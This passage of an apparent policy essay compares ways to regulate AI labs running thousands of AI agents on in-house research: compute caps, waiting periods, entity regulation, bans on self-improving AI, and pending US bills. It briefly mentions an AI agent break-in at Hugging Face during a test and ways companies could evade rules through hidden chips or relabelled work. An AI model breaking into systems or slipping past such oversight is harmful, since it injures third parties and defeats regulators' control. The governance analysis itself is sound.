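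A company could also present the fleet's work as a study of how well the model does AI research. This would be partly true, since the company learns something about the model from every task. A legislator could require the company to discard whatever a study produces. That rule would work for code and training data, which the company can delete, but less well for ideas. If 20,000 instances discover in a "study" that a new training method works, the researchers who read the results can rewrite the code by hand.

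### Limits on agent-hours and computing power

With a limit on quantity, regulators would not have to determine what each output is for. Under an illustrative cap of one million agent-hours of in-house research per quarter, the fleet would reach the limit in 50 hours, while the university team would use about 2% of it in 90 days. The easiest way to evade the cap would be to split the work among subsidiaries. If the lab divided its fleet among 50 of them, each would use 864,000 agent-hours per quarter and stay under the cap, so the law would have to count affiliated companies together. The EU's one-tonne limit for research chemicals has the same weakness.

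Most current proposals measure computing power. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the standard reasons, though for the computing power used to train a model: it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold leaves smaller developers alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring companies to use minimum shares of their computing power for particular purposes. A company might have to use 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and outputs it publishes, which would leave 5% for everything else, including its internal fleet.

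Larsen and Dean later proposed directly capping the share of computing power that a company uses to make its models more capable. In their illustrative breakdown, that share is 66% without any limits. Their blog post about the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), considers a 15% cap and roughly estimates that, if the cap began in January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway speed-up in AI progress) by a year. Computing power used to run models in-house for capability research would count towards the cap, so companies couldn't exclude AI agents doing that research.

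The formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45 shows how much such a cap might slow a company's research. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% leaves 23% of the original computing power. If the amount of labour stayed the same, research would continue at 0.23^0.45, or about 51%, of its former speed. The cap would slow a company more if it had automated more of its research, because AI instances also need chips. If AI instances did all the labour and their number fell in proportion to computing power, research would continue at 23% of its former speed.

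Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to support limits on research computing. He assumes that a company with more productive researchers would also give them more chips. Counting those extra chips separately, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of about 80%. If he is right, a law that limits only what the instances may do would not restrict a large part of what drives progress.

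A cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to research is poorly suited to the fleet, though. Even at ten chips per instance, the fleet would use at most 10% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That would fit under a 15% cap, although the successor's training run would also count toward it. A lab with no customers would exceed the cap because nearly all its work is research. It would have to find customers, move most of its chips to safety work or switch them off. Universities have no customers either, so Dean and Larsen discuss how to limit their scheme to frontier companies.

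*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that regulators should cut computing power for research. In Gan's economic model, a lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe without harming customers too much. If developing AI at full speed had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would lower the chance to 51%. Also cutting capability research would lower it by at most one more percentage point, under the best such rule he tested. The 75% is an assumption, so the model illustrates a trade-off and doesn't predict the actual risk. But it suggests moving computing power in the opposite direction from Larsen and Dean's example, where much of what is taken from research goes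 to customers.

The other difficulty is classification. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition of capability research. They count any work with mixed effects as capability research, which limits how much a company can gain by calling its experiments safety work. Every two weeks, the company would publish its totals and describe perhaps 30 projects it had not classified as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. An auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen still worry about misclassification and companies using chips elsewhere, but they estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% if companies tried seriously to cheat.

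Hidden chips would defeat other rules too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could obey almost any restriction when using the chips that auditors watch and do the forbidden work on others. It could evade a ban on using a new model in-house the same way.

The amount of work is a poor guide to its danger, even when measured perfectly, which is why the EU stopped sorting work on modified microorganisms by volume. A cap set as a percentage of a company's chips also grows with the company. If its stock of chips triples, so does the number it may use for research.

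### A wait or a test before the model may do research

A waiting period depends on how new the model is rather than how many instances run. Amodei's November essay, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), suggests an initial 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day period for each model that advances the frontier.

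Other versions differ mostly in what ends the wait.

- annawang would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, counting from the day the company files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the exact weights, so the company can't later swap in a different checkpoint without the auditor noticing.
- Lifland and colleagues would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
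- Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, would let companies use only models that they have released to the public.

Critics have focused on how little the shorter waiting periods would delay AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Research would continue with the best model that had already finished its wait, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland similarly expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same group's model,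 so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to about 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous abilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

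These objections matter if the purpose of a wait is to slow progress. In a research exemption, a wait may have the more modest purpose of letting a lab learn about the model before thousands of instances start work. During a fourteen-day wait, a lab that ran 1,000 instances on tests around the clock would get 336,000 agent-hours of evidence. If no instance did anything harmful and the tests resembled the real work, that would be enough to meet the 95% standard in the earlier calculation of rare failures.

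However, 14 days is short compared with existing tests. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Fourteen calendar days include only about ten business days. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent about three weeks evaluating it. Those periods gave outsiders time to test a model before customers used it, and it is hard to see why testing a model with access to training systems should take less time.

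Brinton's main concern is secrecy. Using METR's data, he calculates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index. If a company had to release a model before using it for research, the public would see which model was doing the research. The hypothetical lab would have to release its model or leave the fleet switched off. *Beware delaying public deployment* also favours releasing a model before it does in-house AI research, at least when the model is close to fully automating that research.

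Lorica doubts that months of public use would reveal the relevant risks, because ordinary customers don't give a model access to a lab's research tools and training systems. Brinton's rule could also pressure a company to release a model that criminals could misuse, since release would be a condition of faster research. The rule would also need to define "released", because a company could otherwise offer the model at a price almost nobody would pay, or to ten customers for an afternoon.

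A fixed wait only delays the start of the fleet's work. A lab that waits 60 days can still run all 20,000 instances for the next 90 days. The university team is safe under every version if its downloaded model is old enough. Under annawang's version, it is also safe with a new model that is below the floor.

A company might try to avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps, so that no version was significantly more capable than the one before. annawang closes most of this loophole by comparing each new checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small gains add up. Anthropic's wording covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so a team could also spend those 14 days using the model on safety research that happened to make its successor more capable. Dean and Larsen's rule for mixed work would treat that as capability research.

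### Regulating the company as a whole

Before Ball joined the White House's science office, he and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies rather than particular models or uses. A company's duties would begin when its total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, passed a threshold. They expected this to cover a handful of firms, since only five to ten in the United States were then building frontier systems.

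Much of their argument concerns how hard it is to count the computing power behind a single model, and automated AI research makes this harder. A model above a legal threshold might discover a better design, which the company then uses to train a successor with far less computing power. The successor may fall below the threshold even though it is more capable. A legislator could decide that the successor inherits its predecessor's status, but would then have to decide whether this still applies if people contributed half the ideas, or if the successor designs a third model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have too many possible answers, and that different states would choose different ones. Their proposal would cover the company throughout, so nobody would need to trace where each idea came from.

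American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. Under the same approach, an AI company's duties could include protecting secret algorithms or watching for insiders who sabotage safety systems. These duties have little to do with any particular model, so the company would have them whether its staff called their work research or use.

Like the spending test in New York's original bill, the proposal would cover the hypothetical lab even though it has no revenue. The university team would be far below any sensible threshold. A company would gain little from relabelling as long as the law counted all its AI spending. But it could still split the spending among affiliates or pay a contractor to do the research, so the law would have to add those amounts together, as tax and competition law often do with related companies.

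The proposal's weakness is that Ball and Ramakrishnan decide which companies the law should cover but deliberately leave open the hardest choice, which is what those companies should have to do. A legislator who wanted to require testing before a company "uses" a new model would still have to define use, though only for a few large companies with lawyers. Spending may also become a worse guide to danger. They warn that automated research could reduce the computing power needed for training and so weaken thresholds based on it. The same savings could let a small lab build a frontier model without spending enough to come under their rule.

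Outside evaluators could provide some of the missing oversight. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving them roughly the same access as employees and having them assess the company continuously. They would examine at least how the company monitors its agents, what permissions the agents have and whether its models are aligned, and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. An evaluator inside the lab could see what the agents were doing without needing a legal ruling on whether it was research. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

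Another option, described in a Lawfare article, is a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. It could revise a definition of internal use faster than Congress could. Critics fear that the industry would capture it. The article argues that the right governance rules and a strong supervisor could limit this danger. However, the companies that know most about in-house research also have the most to gain from a narrow definition.

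### Banning AI that builds better AI

Some members of Congress want to forbid much of this work. Representative Greg Casar has called a ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026). That ban would be narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, which would also pause advanced AI development. Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

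A ban follows from the belief that nobody can yet do this research safely, which the AI Futures Project largely shares. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He and his colleagues think a temporary pause would be relatively simple to enforce, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

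The definition is harder to write if the law bans only self-improvement. Lorica asks whether a coding agent would count if it improved a training pipeline, or if it also ran experiments and chose the best results. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters data, which companies have had them do for years. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this.

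The hypothetical lab falls between full automation and ordinary use of AI tools. If the ban applied only where no human intervened, a lab with 300 researchers could avoid it by having one of them approve each major step, even if that person had read very little. If it applied to any AI help in building AI, it would stop the fleet but also the university team and almost every programmer who works on AI. A workable ban would have to draw a line in between, for example by limiting how many decisions people may leave to AI systems or how capable those systems may be. Such a ban would start to resemble the quantity limits and waiting periods.

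Opponents also argue that a ban would give China the lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that a few months of research matter less. His argument supports slowing research more than stopping it, because a country that stops for long enough may lose the benefit of having more chips. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. He expects governments to try to slow AI anyway, and worries they will choose a flawed method because nobody has worked out a good one.

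### The bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 were more developed, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. California's duties on internal use would therefore survive.

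The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement wouldn't by itself stop the hypothetical lab from using an unreleased model for research. The lab could run its fleet for 90 days and need approval only to release the model or its successor. If the approval process were slow, the bill might widen the gap between internal and public models that worries Brinton. The government's separate power to block dangerous models could change this if it extends to models that stay inside a company.

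The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would affect research use more directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could observe a fleet at work. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would plausibly cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if it happened during a test. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, so it could slow research without deciding whether the research was exempt. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for six consecutive 90-day projects.

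Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Amodei's essay goes further than both that bill and Anthropic's October draft. He wants the government to be able to block internal training and internal deployment, as well as releases, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He also wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. Lifland supports the powers to block internal training and internal deployment but expects arguments over what counts as unacceptable, because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

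### Results of the three tests

The table treats versions of an answer separately where their results differ.

| Answer | Reaches the 20,000 instances? | Leaves the university team free? | Escape by relabelling or splitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate only harm | Only once they harm someone or are about to | Yes | Hard to relabel harm, but easy to miss faults passed to a successor |
| Exempt a model only while it is the object of study | Yes | Only with a capability floor | Yes, by calling the work a test and keeping the ideas |
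| Cap agent-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless affiliates count together |
| Cap the research share of computing power | Yes for the lab with no customers; perhaps not for a large company | Only if the cap is limited to frontier companies | Yes, through misclassified work or hidden chips |
| Fixed wait of 14 to 90 days | Delays them | Yes, with a capability floor | Small upgrades can avoid it unless their gains add up |
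| Nine-month lag | Yes, until the model is old enough | Yes, if its model is old enough or the rule covers only large companies | Hidden chips |
| Released models only | Yes, until the lab releases the model | Yes | Token releases |
| Regulate the company | Yes, with duties still to decide | Yes | Hard to relabel; splitting works unless affiliates count together |
| Ban AI that builds better AI | Depends on the definition | Not if any AI help counts | Yes, if a human signature is enough |

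Entity-based regulation does best on these tests, but partly because it leaves open what the company must do. It is more useful for choosing who has duties than for replacing those duties. The waiting periods specify a duty but need some way to leave out small developers. A legislator could combine the two by requiring companies above a spending threshold to file each new model with an auditor and test it for at least 20 business days before relying on its work. The university team would fall below the threshold, so it would not have to decide whether it was studying its model or using it.

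elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&amp;D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine a lag with a cap on research computing if politics allowed. The cap would slow research at once, while the lag would bring longer-term benefits. They slightly prefer the cap if they have to choose, but think the two are close enough that advocates should push for whichever is more feasible. For the research exemption, the lag has one advantage that doesn't depend on speed: somebody gets to examine the model before 20,000 copies of it start work.
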